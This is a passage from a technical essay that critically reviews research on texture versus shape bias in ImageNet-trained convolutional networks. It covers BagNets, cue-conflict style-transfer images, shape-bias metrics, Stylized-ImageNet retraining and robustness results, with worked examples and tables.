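The BagNets' accuracy shows that local evidence is enough to do well on ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks use only local evidence. Similarly, correct answers on silhouettes do not show that networks ignore fur. Brendel and Bethge argue that ImageNet alone cannot force a network to learn how the parts of an object belong together, because the network can solve the task without doing so. This seems right, but training changes the weights wherever that reduces the error, so a network may also learn a cue it does not need.

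Brendel and Bethge compared ordinary networks with BagNets in several ways to find out which cues the ordinary networks use. The simplest was to correlate their class scores. VGG-16's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with BagNet-9's, 0.79 with BagNet-17's and 0.88 with BagNet-33's. BagNet-33 also tended to struggle with the same classes as the ordinary networks. Neither comparison is much evidence of which cues the networks use. Some classes are hard by any method, for instance because they look alike or have poor labels, and two networks that are both usually right will have correlated scores whatever cues they use. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann point out more generally that two systems can reach similar accuracy with very different strategies.

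Masking is more informative, because it changes the image and measures the effect. Brendel and Bethge used the BagNets to find the most important places in a photograph, hid 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels there (about 13 per cent of the image), and recorded the probability that an ordinary network still gave to its leading class. For comparison they chose squares with four standard methods that trace a network's output back to the pixels. The best of these was DeepLIFT. These methods had full access to the network under test, and the BagNets had none. A lower number means that the hidden squares mattered more:

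| Network tested | Squares chosen by BagNet-17 | Squares chosen by DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |

(ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50. DenseNet-169 is another deep network, with many direct connections between layers.)

So ordinary networks depend on the same parts of an image as BagNets. That is good evidence that they use local features there, but it does not rule out that they use other information too. Hiding a flamingo's beak also hides the relation between the beak and the neck, so a network that relied on that relation would also do badly.

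### Do distant parts interact?

The comparison that bears most directly on this is a test of whether distant parts of the image affect the score independently. In a BagNet they must. If the hidden patches are far enough apart, the drop in a class score from hiding all of them together equals the sum of the drops from hiding each one alone:

score(image) − score(all hidden) = Σᵢ [score(image) − score(patch *i* hidden)]

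In the flamingo example, suppose that a hidden patch scores zero. Hiding the beak lowers the flamingo average by 1.25, hiding the leg lowers it by 0.5, and hiding both lowers it by the sum, 1.75. Now suppose a different network also adds 2 points to the flamingo score whenever a beak appears above a leg. Hiding the beak then lowers the score by 3.25 and hiding the leg lowers it by 2.5, which add up to 5.75. But hiding both lowers it by only 3.75, since this removes the 2 points only once. The difference between 5.75 and 3.75 shows that the network combines the two parts.

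Brendel and Bethge divided photographs into a grid and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. They measured how closely the summed effects of the single replacements on a network's output correlated with the effect of replacing all the patches together. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

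For VGG-16, this fits well with the results from the texturised images, and together they suggest fairly strongly that the network relies mostly on local evidence. However, the correlation can be high even when there is some interaction. If the network in the example lost the same 2 points in every photograph, the two sides would always differ by 2 but still correlate perfectly.

The case is much weaker for deeper networks. They showed stronger interactions, and masking affected them less, which Brendel and Bethge attribute to larger spatial relationships. These networks may also have more local evidence left when some is hidden, or have been more confident to begin with. The texturising method does not work with ResNets and DenseNets, and researchers did not fully understand why in 2019, so there is no equivalent of the 79.4 per cent for them. In their abstract, Brendel and Bethge nevertheless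 suggest that deep networks improved on older bag-of-features classifiers mostly through better fine-tuning, without a qualitatively different strategy. In their discussion, they make a more careful claim that the evidence does support, which is that many networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part".

Stronger interaction also does not mean that the deeper networks use global shape. A network could treat fur as better evidence for "cat" when the picture also contains an eye, wherever the eye is. The fur and the eye would then interact over any distance, even though the network ignores how they are arranged.

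## Images whose shape and texture disagree

BagNets and texturised photographs show how much a network can do with local evidence, but neither tests what happens when shape and texture indicate different objects. Baker and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 40 silhouettes, each covered in the texture of a different object. For 31 of them, VGG-19's first guess matched neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues ran a much larger version of this test. They took shapes and textures from pictures that the networks already classified correctly, blended them into cue-conflict images that look more like natural pictures, and showed the same images to people.

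The belief that CNNs are biased towards texture comes largely from this experiment and is still held. For example, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) take it as their starting point in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*.

### Choosing the pictures

The experiment used 16 categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). For each category, Geirhos and colleagues collected ten photographs of single objects on a white background and three pictures of textures. The animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur that filled the frame. Suitable pictures were harder to find for man-made objects, so those texture pictures typically showed many copies of the object side by side, such as a shop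 display of clocks. Because 11 of the 16 categories are man-made, much of what the experiment counts as texture consists of small, complete shapes.

The networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and each chose among its usual 1,000 classes. Geirhos and colleagues then mapped this choice to one of the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". They replaced any object photograph or texture picture that at least one of the four networks misclassified. Without this check, a network might choose the shape's category over the texture's only because it had never recognised the texture.

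The check favours texture, though. A texture picture contains only texture, so passing the check shows that the texture is enough by itself, but a photograph of a cat contains both cues, and a network could recognise it by the fur. The networks did not have to recognise the shapes alone, and tests with silhouettes and edges showed that they often couldn't.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of the 7,680 images that combining every object with every texture would have given. They made five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of these images the two categories are the same, for example a bicycle with bicycle texture. They excluded those from the analysis, which left 1,200 images whose shape and texture categories conflict.

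### How style transfer blends two pictures

To make the images, they used iterative style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, introduced for repainting photographs in the manner of famous artworks. It needs a content image, here the photograph of a cat, and a style image, here the elephant skin. VGG-19 measures how well a new image matches each of them. Its weights stay fixed throughout, and only the pixels of the new image change:

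1. Run the content image through VGG-19 and record every filter's response at every position in one fairly deep layer.
2. Run the style image through VGG-19 and record the Gram matrices of five layers, from shallow to deep.
3. Start a new image as random noise, run it through VGG-19 and record the same quantities.
4. Calculate how far the new image is from both targets, and adjust each pixel slightly to reduce that error.
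5. Repeat the last two steps until the image settles.

The error has two parts. Write F for the new image's responses and C for those of the content image, with filters *i* and positions *p*. Then

content loss = ½ Σ (Fᵢ(p) − Cᵢ(p))²

For the style, write G for the Gram matrix of the new image in a given layer and A for that of the style image. If the layer has N filters and M positions, it contributes

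style loss = (1 / 4N²M²) Σ (G(i, j) − A(i, j))²

and the method averages this over the five layers. The total to minimise is α × content loss + β × style loss, where α and β are weights that the experimenter sets.

The earlier Gram matrix example, with two filters and four positions, shows why the two losses preserve different things. The rearrangement changed filter A's responses from 2, 0, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 0, 2 and filter B's from 1, 0, 3, 0 to 0, 3, 0, 1. The Gram matrix stayed the same, so the style loss between the two versions is zero. The content loss compares the responses position by position. The squared differences add up to 10 for filter A and 20 for filter B, and the content loss is half their sum, or 15. Keeping the content loss low therefore holds the cat's ears and legs in place, while elephant skin in any arrangement can keep the style loss low.

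Gatys and colleagues note that usually no image perfectly matches both the content of the photograph and the target style, so each blend is a compromise that depends on how the two are weighted. With a very high style weight, the photograph's content hardly showed, while with a very high content weight, the photograph was easy to identify but the style matched less well. The share of texture answers in a cue-conflict experiment would presumably shift with these weights too. The comparison between people and networks is safer than the share itself, because both saw the same images.

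### How people took the test

In each trial, participants looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds. They then saw the image for 200 milliseconds and a patch of noise for another 200, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. (One version of the paper gives 300 milliseconds for the image in its main text, but the stated trial length of 2.2 seconds only adds up with 200.) The noise was meant to limit feedback from later to earlier stages of the visual system. This made the comparison with the four networks fairer, because they only pass signals forward.

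Ten people each judged all 1,280 images, which took 47 minutes. The whole study had nine experiments with 97 people and 48,560 trials, and nobody took part in more than one experiment. Participants were told to click on the object category they saw and to guess if unsure. Their instructions included the line "There is no right or wrong answer, we are interested in your subjective impression". The cue-conflict experiments therefore had no bonus for accuracy, unlike those with a clear correct answer.

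### Each cue without a competitor

Before the conflict test, Geirhos and colleagues measured how well networks and people did when the cues didn't conflict. They used the object photographs in colour and in grey, black silhouettes of the same objects, drawings of their edges made by a standard edge detector, and the texture pictures. These are the percentages correct:

| Images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
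|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Grey photographs | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouettes | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
| Edges | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |
| Textures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The networks scored perfectly on colour photographs and textures because the set excluded any picture that a network got wrong. With outlines, all four networks beat the score of about 6 per cent expected from guessing among 16 categories, so they could use an outline when nothing competed with it. But they were much less reliable with outlines than with textures, so the conflict test combined two cues that the networks could not use equally well.

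People did better with edges than with silhouettes, probably because edge drawings also include the contours inside the object. The networks did worse, and ResNet-50 lost two thirds of its correct answers. As in the earlier experiments with outlines, this could be because thin lines on white are unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs.

### Which cue wins

In the conflict test, people answered almost entirely by shape and the networks mostly by texture. The percentages leave out all answers that matched neither cue:

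| | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

The paper's best-known image is a cat with the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 assigned it probabilities of 63.9 per cent for "Indian elephant", 26.4 per cent for "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6 per cent for "black swan". The same three classes ranked highest, in the same order, for the elephant skin alone. The cat classes shared the remaining small fraction of 1 per cent.

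The network may still have found evidence of a cat. Softmax exaggerates differences between raw scores, so a class that scores 7 points below the leader gets only about a thousandth of the leader's probability. The network's answer to a cue-conflict image shows which cue influenced that answer more, but not how much more.

The simple network from the first section adds S + 3T, where S is +1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's, and T is +1 for cat fur and −1 for elephant skin. A second network adds 2.9S + 3T. For a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the totals are −2 and −0.1, so both networks classify the image as an elephant. Both would choose the texture's class every time, so a cue-conflict test could not tell them apart. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, though, the outline contributes 1 of the first network's 4 points and 2.9 of the second's 5.9. Real networks give a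 mixture of shape and texture answers because real images vary in how clear each cue is.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that these four networks usually classify the conflict images by texture, while people nearly always classify them by shape. They did not show that the networks lack information about shape, and their own results with silhouettes are evidence against that. They also did not show that the networks ignore shape in ordinary photographs, where the two cues agree and their effects add up. The conflict test cannot fully support their summary that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures rather than global object shapes", because it did not measure the effect of changing the shape in an ordinary photograph.

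### The shape-bias formula and what it leaves out

The figures for shape answers in the last table are what researchers call shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the same images and reported the two percentages used to calculate shape bias. Their ResNet-50 gave the shape's category for 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture's for 48.4 per cent. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 per cent.

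The network gave neither answer for the remaining 39.9 per cent of the images, which are left out of the calculation. The shape bias of 19.5 per cent is therefore a share of only the images that got a shape or texture answer. The network chose texture for about 80 per cent of those, or slightly less than half of all the images. Geirhos and colleagues also say that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard to recognise for both people and networks.

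Because it is a ratio, shape bias can also rise without the network giving many more shape answers. Hermann and colleagues trained some networks in two stages, first on a task without class labels and then with a new classifier on top that learned the ImageNet classes. In one task the network had to work out how far a picture had been rotated. In another, called "exemplar", it learned to respond similarly to altered copies of the same picture. These are their results, in per cent, beside networks trained with labels throughout:

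| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 13.5 | 48.2 | 38.3 | 21.9 |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 14.2 | 29.8 | 56.0 | 32.3 |
| AlexNet, labels | 17.5 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 29.8 |
| AlexNet, exemplar | 12.6 | 29.5 | 57.9 | 29.9 |

Rotation training raised ResNet-50's shape bias by about 10 points, but the share of images it classified by shape rose by only 0.7 points. Nearly all of the change in bias came from a fall in texture answers, most of which became answers that matched neither cue. The two AlexNets have almost the same shape bias, although the one trained with labels matched either shape or texture in 59 per cent of the images and the other in only 42 per cent.

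A network that recognised nothing and guessed at random among the 16 categories would have a shape bias of 50 per cent, because it would choose the shape's category for one image in 16 and the texture's equally often. All four networks in the original experiment had a lower shape bias.

Guessing doesn't explain ResNet-50's preference for texture, however. Suppose it guessed evenly among the categories whenever it recognised neither cue. To answer wrongly on 39.9 per cent of the images, it would have to guess on about 46 per cent of them, and lucky guesses would add about 2.9 percentage points each to its shape and texture answers. Removing these lowers its shape bias to about 16 per cent, which makes the preference for texture slightly stronger.

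Shape bias also varies between copies of the same architecture. Geirhos and colleagues measured a shape bias of 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, while Hermann and colleagues, who trained their own copy, measured 28.2 per cent. For VGG-16 the figures were 17.2 and 11.2 per cent. These gaps presumably come mostly from details of training, and they are about as large as many differences between architectures. All of these networks prefer texture, but ranking architectures by a few points of shape bias means little unless they were trained in the same way.

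### Did people just follow the instructions?

People might have answered by shape because they took "object category" to mean the shape. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues showed the same images to two more groups of ten people. They told one group to ignore the texture and click on the shape's category, and the results were almost identical to those with neutral instructions. They told the other group to ignore the shape and click on the texture's category, but it still showed a substantial shape bias. Its median response time was also longer, at 942 milliseconds against 828.

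Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people use shape by default and find it extremely hard to ignore. Even people told to answer by texture did not behave like the networks, so the wording of the task can't explain the difference between people and networks.

Hermann and colleagues found in the same data that people trying to name the texture were right only 14.2 per cent of the time, when guessing gives about 6 per cent. A different group had recognised 90 per cent of the original texture pictures, so either the competing shape got in the way or style transfer had made the textures hard to recognise. If the textures were hard to recognise, the figure of 95.9 per cent partly reflects how visible they were, not only which cue people preferred. Showing people a piece of the transferred texture without the object would help separate these explanations.

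### Other networks and another way of making the images

Geirhos and colleagues found similar preferences in three networks beyond the original four: ResNet-152, which is much deeper, DenseNet-121, and SqueezeNet, which is compressed to very few weights. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of labelled photographs, preferred texture much as one trained on ImageNet did. The preference is therefore not specific to ImageNet's photographs or classes, although training on either collection might favour texture for similar reasons. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether other training images would reverse the preference by retraining networks on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with each picture repainted in the style of a random painting.

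The way the images are made is a more serious concern. The style loss covers the whole picture, so style transfer puts elephant skin on the white background as well as on the cat, and the texture fills a larger area than the object. The method also relies on VGG-19, which was trained on ImageNet, so the images are not independent of the networks under test, as Hermann and colleagues point out. The "texture" that style transfer preserves is whatever such a network registers, and that may suit other CNNs better than it suits people.

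The last control avoids both problems. Geirhos and colleagues filled object outlines with textures on a white background, much as Baker and colleagues had done. They rotated the textures by ten angles for more variety and showed 160 of these silhouettes to each of 32 people. People again favoured shape. The networks preferred texture less strongly than with style transfer, which fits the slight preference Baker and colleagues had found.

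The difference between people and networks appears with both kinds of image, which makes it more credible. The results also suggest that style transfer accounts for part of the strength of the networks' texture preference. Filled silhouettes lack the contours inside the object, which should make shape harder to use, yet the networks' preference for texture was weaker with them. This may be because the style-transfer images have extra texture in the background, but the filled silhouettes also have a sharp edge against white that makes their outline unusually clear.

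Geirhos and colleagues consider these results much harder to interpret, because filled silhouettes don't separate shape from texture as clearly as style transfer does. But style transfer may not separate them cleanly either, since the "texture" of a clock is a display of small clocks, which are themselves clock-shaped. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) have since rejected tests that force a choice between conflicting cues, and argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that CNNs rely mainly on local shape.

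## Retraining on images repainted in random styles

BagNets can classify most ImageNet photographs from small patches, so training on those photographs may not require a network to learn much more. Geirhos and colleagues thought this could explain the texture preference. To test the idea, they retrained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer helps to predict the class.

### Making Stylized-ImageNet

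Every ImageNet photograph was repainted once, in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so each painting was used about 16 times on average, mostly for photographs of different classes. One lemur might get the brushwork of a seascape and another that of a portrait, so a picture's texture is almost no help in predicting its class.

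The style transfer used for the cue-conflict images adjusts the pixels of each picture over many rounds, which would have taken far too long for all of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used AdaIN (adaptive instance normalisation), a faster method that Huang and Belongie published in 2017. It runs the photograph and the painting through a trained network and gives each of the photograph's feature maps the mean and standard deviation of the painting's. A second network then turns the altered maps back into a picture. A value x in one of the photograph's maps becomes

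new value = σₛ × (x − μ) / σ + μₛ

where μ and σ are the map's mean and standard deviation for the photograph, and μₛ and σₛ are those for the painting.

Suppose a feature map has the values 1, 3, 1 and 3 at four positions. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the painting's map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the new values are 6, 14, 6 and 14. The layout is the same, with the high values still in the second and fourth positions, but the level and contrast now come from the painting.

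Repainting replaces the photograph's colours as well as its texture. It also affects shape, because brushstrokes can blur or break up fine contours.

AdaIN's second advantage was that the training images came from a different style-transfer method than the cue-conflict test images. The networks were still trained on over a million style-transferred images, which may have made the test images more familiar. But the retrained ResNet-50 also classified images by shape more often than the ordinary one when tested on silhouettes filled with texture, which involve no style transfer.

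### A ResNet-50 that prefers shape

Retraining raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent for people. Geirhos and colleagues also retrained the BagNets and measured the top-5 accuracy of all four networks on both kinds of image:

| Network | Trained on ordinary, tested on ordinary | Trained on ordinary, tested on repainted | Trained on repainted, tested on repainted | Trained on repainted, tested on ordinary |
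|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 mostly failed on repainted images, while the retrained one did better on ordinary photographs than on repainted images. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that what a network learns from repainted images generalises well to photographs. However, their retrained networks started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because this gave better results than starting from scratch. The 82.6 per cent may therefore be partly due to the earlier training. Retraining also lowered ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent.

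The BagNets test whether repainting removes the local evidence. BagNet-9 falls from 70.0 per cent on ordinary images to 10.0 on repainted ones, even after retraining, so tiny patches are enough to classify most photographs but few repainted images. ResNet-50 loses only 14 points. Repainted images are harder for every network, but a difference this large shows that ResNet-50 uses something that a 9-pixel patch doesn't contain.

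Patches of 33 pixels keep a good deal of useful evidence after repainting, since BagNet-33 still gets 48.9 per cent on Stylized-ImageNet, when guessing would give 0.5. Some of that evidence is presumably local shape. Geirhos and colleagues' claim that Stylized-ImageNet forces a network to integrate information over long distances is therefore too strong. ResNet-50 leads BagNet-33 by 30 points here, but as with ordinary photographs, the lead need not come from global shape. The retrained network's score on images with rearranged patches is more direct evidence on this point.

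### Detection and distorted images

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary and repainted images together, then trained a copy of it further on ordinary images alone. They called the copy Shape-ResNet. To see whether the networks were useful for other tasks, they built each into an object detector, a system that draws boxes around objects, and tested it on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs.

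To measure robustness, they used ImageNet-C, which corrupts ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression. Its score compares a network's errors with AlexNet's. A score of 100 means the network makes as many errors as AlexNet, and lower scores are better.

| Training images | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Detection score (higher is better) | Corruption error (lower is better) |
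|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ordinary (Shape-ResNet) | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Joint training reduced the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions, although the training images included none of them. The exceptions were zoom blur and changes in brightness. Shape-ResNet was the best at detection and slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on clean photographs.

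But the network trained only on repainted images did not improve at detection and did slightly worse on corrupted images overall. Its error fell for noise (from 79.8 to 71.2 for Gaussian noise) but rose sharply for some kinds of blur (from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur). Its lower accuracy on clean photographs probably accounts for some of the extra errors.

The same network did much better on a separate set of distorted images from 16 broad categories, beating the ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly every distortion, including noise and low contrast, and coming close to human accuracy. Blurring was again the exception. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail, and that the network learned to rely on sharp edges, which blurring removes.

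Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to shape, arguing that noise, rain and snow easily disturb a texture but leave the object's shape much the same. This is plausible, but their results support it only weakly. The networks that improved at detection had trained on both original and repainted images and had seen twice as many pictures, and Shape-ResNet then made another 60 passes through ImageNet. An ordinary network with the same amount of extra training would have been a fairer comparison.

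Shape-ResNet may not even have preferred shape, because its training ended with further training on ordinary ImageNet. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that after the same step, the network trained on repainted images went back to preferring texture, choosing it 79.7 per cent of the time.

### Separating repainting from shape preference

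Repainting the training images increases a network's preference for shape, but it also makes the images much more varied, and variety alone could make a network more robust. To find out which change matters, one has to raise shape preference without repainting, or repaint without raising shape preference as much. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) did both in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*

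They used 20 ImageNet classes and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They trained one network on edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of the contours in each photograph. Edge maps contain no surface texture, so they encourage a network to use shape. They trained a second network on repainted edge maps, and a third on an even blend of repainted edge maps and the original photographs, which restores the natural textures. Each network then trained on its special images and ordinary photographs together, and all of them reached about 87 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs.

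The table gives the number of shape and texture answers to 100 cue-conflict images, and the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions:

| Special training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
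| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. The blended images gave the highest accuracy with only 22 shape answers. Every network that trained on some form of repainting was more robust than the two that didn't.

Mummadi and colleagues concluded that repainting is a strong form of data augmentation, in which training on altered copies of pictures makes a network less sensitive to such alterations. On this account, the shape preference is a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs in the training set worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

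The test used only 100 images, but the pattern also appeared with other architectures and with 200 classes. With ResNet-50, for example, training with edge maps raised the number of shape answers from 65 to 164 out of 400 but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 58.0 to 52.2 per cent. Training with repainted photographs gave fewer shape answers (141) but an accuracy of 78.2 per cent.

This is good evidence against the idea that making a network prefer shape is enough to make it robust. Some use of shape may still help, since the network trained on blended images gave twice as many shape answers as the ordinary one. The kind of shape a network learns may also matter. A network that learned from clean, thin contours could easily fail when noise breaks them up, while one that learned from contours under heavy brushstrokes might not.

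### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for the link across a much wider range of training methods. They compared 48 networks, all with the ResNet-50 architecture and all trained on ImageNet without extra data. Fixing the architecture matters because a design that happens to be both robust and shape-preferring could otherwise create a misleading correlation. Fifteen of the networks came from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny pixel changes calculated to make it fail. (One of the fifteen had the size of those changes set to zero.)

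The only regular pattern they found across all the networks was that a higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness to attack was highest when shape and texture were about balanced, at a shape bias near 50 per cent, and fell on either side. The other networks showed a moderate link between shape bias and accuracy on sketches, paintings and similar pictures, but not on corrupted photographs. Three of the 48 show why no single trend fits (all figures are percentages):

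| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Sketches | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 24.1 | 18.4 |
| Repainted images only | 81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 | 12.3 |
| Improved recipe from the PyTorch software library | 17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 28.4 | 39.9 |

The network with the improved recipe has a slightly stronger texture bias than the original but does far better on corruptions and attacks. Training on repainted images helps most with sketches. This makes sense because sketches lack the textures of ImageNet photographs, so a network that depends on those textures loses the main information it uses.

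These are correlations, and Gavrikov and Keuper say they can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect. Training methods differ in many ways, and their other differences could easily hide a small benefit of shape preference. Still, if shape preference were the main source of robustness, it should predict robustness much better than it does. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise treats the causal claim as only a hypothesis.

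Even so, the claim still appears in recent papers. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) says that many studies link a high shape bias to better performance on unfamiliar kinds of images. Networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet also remain a standard comparison, as in *The Shape of Events* (2026), which measures the shape bias of nine ResNet-34s.

Part of the confusion may come from the cue-conflict test itself. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compared its results with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Among ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, those with a stronger texture bias were more accurate, as Gavrikov and Keuper had found, but among different architectures trained the same way, those with a stronger shape bias were more accurate.

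Kim and colleagues therefore made separate images for the two cues, with white contours on black for shape and rearranged patches from inside the object for texture. They scored each network by the reciprocal of the correct class's rank among all 1,000 classes, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 1/2. By this measure, more accurate networks were better at recognising both shape and texture. They also had a stronger shape bias, whether the networks differed in training or in architecture.

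I would expect the first result, because a more accurate network will probably rank the right class higher on most recognisable images. The second result is more interesting, but the choice of images makes clear answers more likely. The shape images show classes with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses, and the texture images show other classes with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. Kim and colleagues also judged their test partly by whether it showed the effects they expected from each kind of training. Since they measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, their results don't settle the dispute over robustness.

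### New shape information or new weights?

The retraining experiment shows most clearly that convolutional networks can classify by shape when texture is useless for the task. ResNet-50 kept the same layers and kinds of filters, and only its training images changed. So the architecture alone can't explain why the ordinary network relies more on texture.

The retrained network's shape bias of 81 per cent does not show what the ordinary network had already learned about shape, because retraining could change every weight in ResNet-50. The simple network from the first section adds S + 3T, where S comes from the outline and T from the surface. If retraining changed the sum to 3S + T, the total for a cat's outline filled with elephant skin would change from −2 to 2, and the network would call it a cat. Retraining could produce the new sum by giving more weight to an S that the network already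 computed, or by teaching it to compute S for the first time from the repainted images.

Mummadi and colleagues also tried retraining a much smaller part of the network. Their ResNet-18 has normalisation layers, which bring feature maps to a standard mean and spread and then apply a learned scale and shift to each map. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, they froze all the filters and adjusted only these scales and shifts, using repainted images. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, close to the 144 from a network fully trained on repainted photographs.

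They concluded that ordinary networks do learn shape features but give them little weight. This is the more likely explanation, since the filters could not change. It isn't certain, because new scales and shifts in one layer alter the next layer's input, and over many layers this can change what the same filters respond to.

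## Which parts of training produce the texture preference

Retraining on Stylized-ImageNet can reverse ResNet-50's preference for texture, but ordinary training contains no repainted images, so the experiment doesn't show where the preference comes from. Hermann and colleagues first tested whether texture is easier than shape for a convolutional network to learn. They then changed ordinary ImageNet training one factor at a time, varying how the images were cropped and altered, what task the network learned, and which architecture it had.

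### Learning letters made of letters

If convolution itself favoured texture, a CNN should need more examples to learn shape labels than texture labels. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using between 5 and 100 per cent of the training images. They trained one copy of each network to name the shape and another to name the texture.

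They used three sets of images. The first was the cue-conflict set of Geirhos and colleagues. The second was a set of corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, with the object counting as the shape and the corruption as the texture. The third was a set of Navon figures, introduced by the psychologist David Navon in the 1970s. Each is a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as a large H made of small S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

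The Navon figures give the fairest comparison because both tasks have the same 26 answers and the same letter forms, which differ only in size, and a perfect learner could get every image right in either task. With cue-conflict images, a network may learn texture badly because style transfer has spoiled it, and the best possible score is unknown. Combining every letter with every other letter at five positions gave 3,250 Navon images, each tilted by up to 45 degrees. Hermann and colleagues tested large letters on figures built from three small letters that did not appear in training, so memorising combinations would not have helped.

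AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to do so. BagNet-17, which uses only information from patches 17 pixels wide, did better on the small letters. This suggests that recognising the large letters requires information from more than one small patch, and that AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to use it.

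This is good evidence that a CNN can learn a large form as readily as a small one, but it is weaker evidence about learning from photographs. A large H always has the same arrangement of strokes, apart from its tilt and position, while a cat's outline changes with its pose and the camera angle. Fur may still be the easier cue to learn from pictures of cats.

### How random crops remove the outline

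Training programs usually alter each photograph every time they use it. The standard ImageNet recipe crops the photograph to a random rectangle covering 8 to 100 per cent of its area and resizes the crop to 224 by 224 pixels. The smallest crops are about 28 per cent as wide and as high as the photograph, and nearly half of all crops contain less than half of its area.

Suppose an elephant fills most of a photograph. A small crop might show part of its flank, an ear or the top of a leg, but the label is still "elephant". Most of these crops contain wrinkled skin, but few contain the whole outline, so skin predicts the label more reliably than the arrangement of trunk, body and legs. The crop's width also varies from 0.75 to 1.33 times its height, so resizing it to a square distorts the animal's proportions. Cropping preserves local shape better than overall shape, because many crops include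 a whole ear or eye.

A centre crop takes the same central part of the photograph every time, which usually keeps most of the object in view. Hermann and colleagues trained four architectures with each kind of crop (all figures are percentages):

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Top-1 accuracy, random crops | Top-1 accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2 | 37.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
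| VGG-16 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
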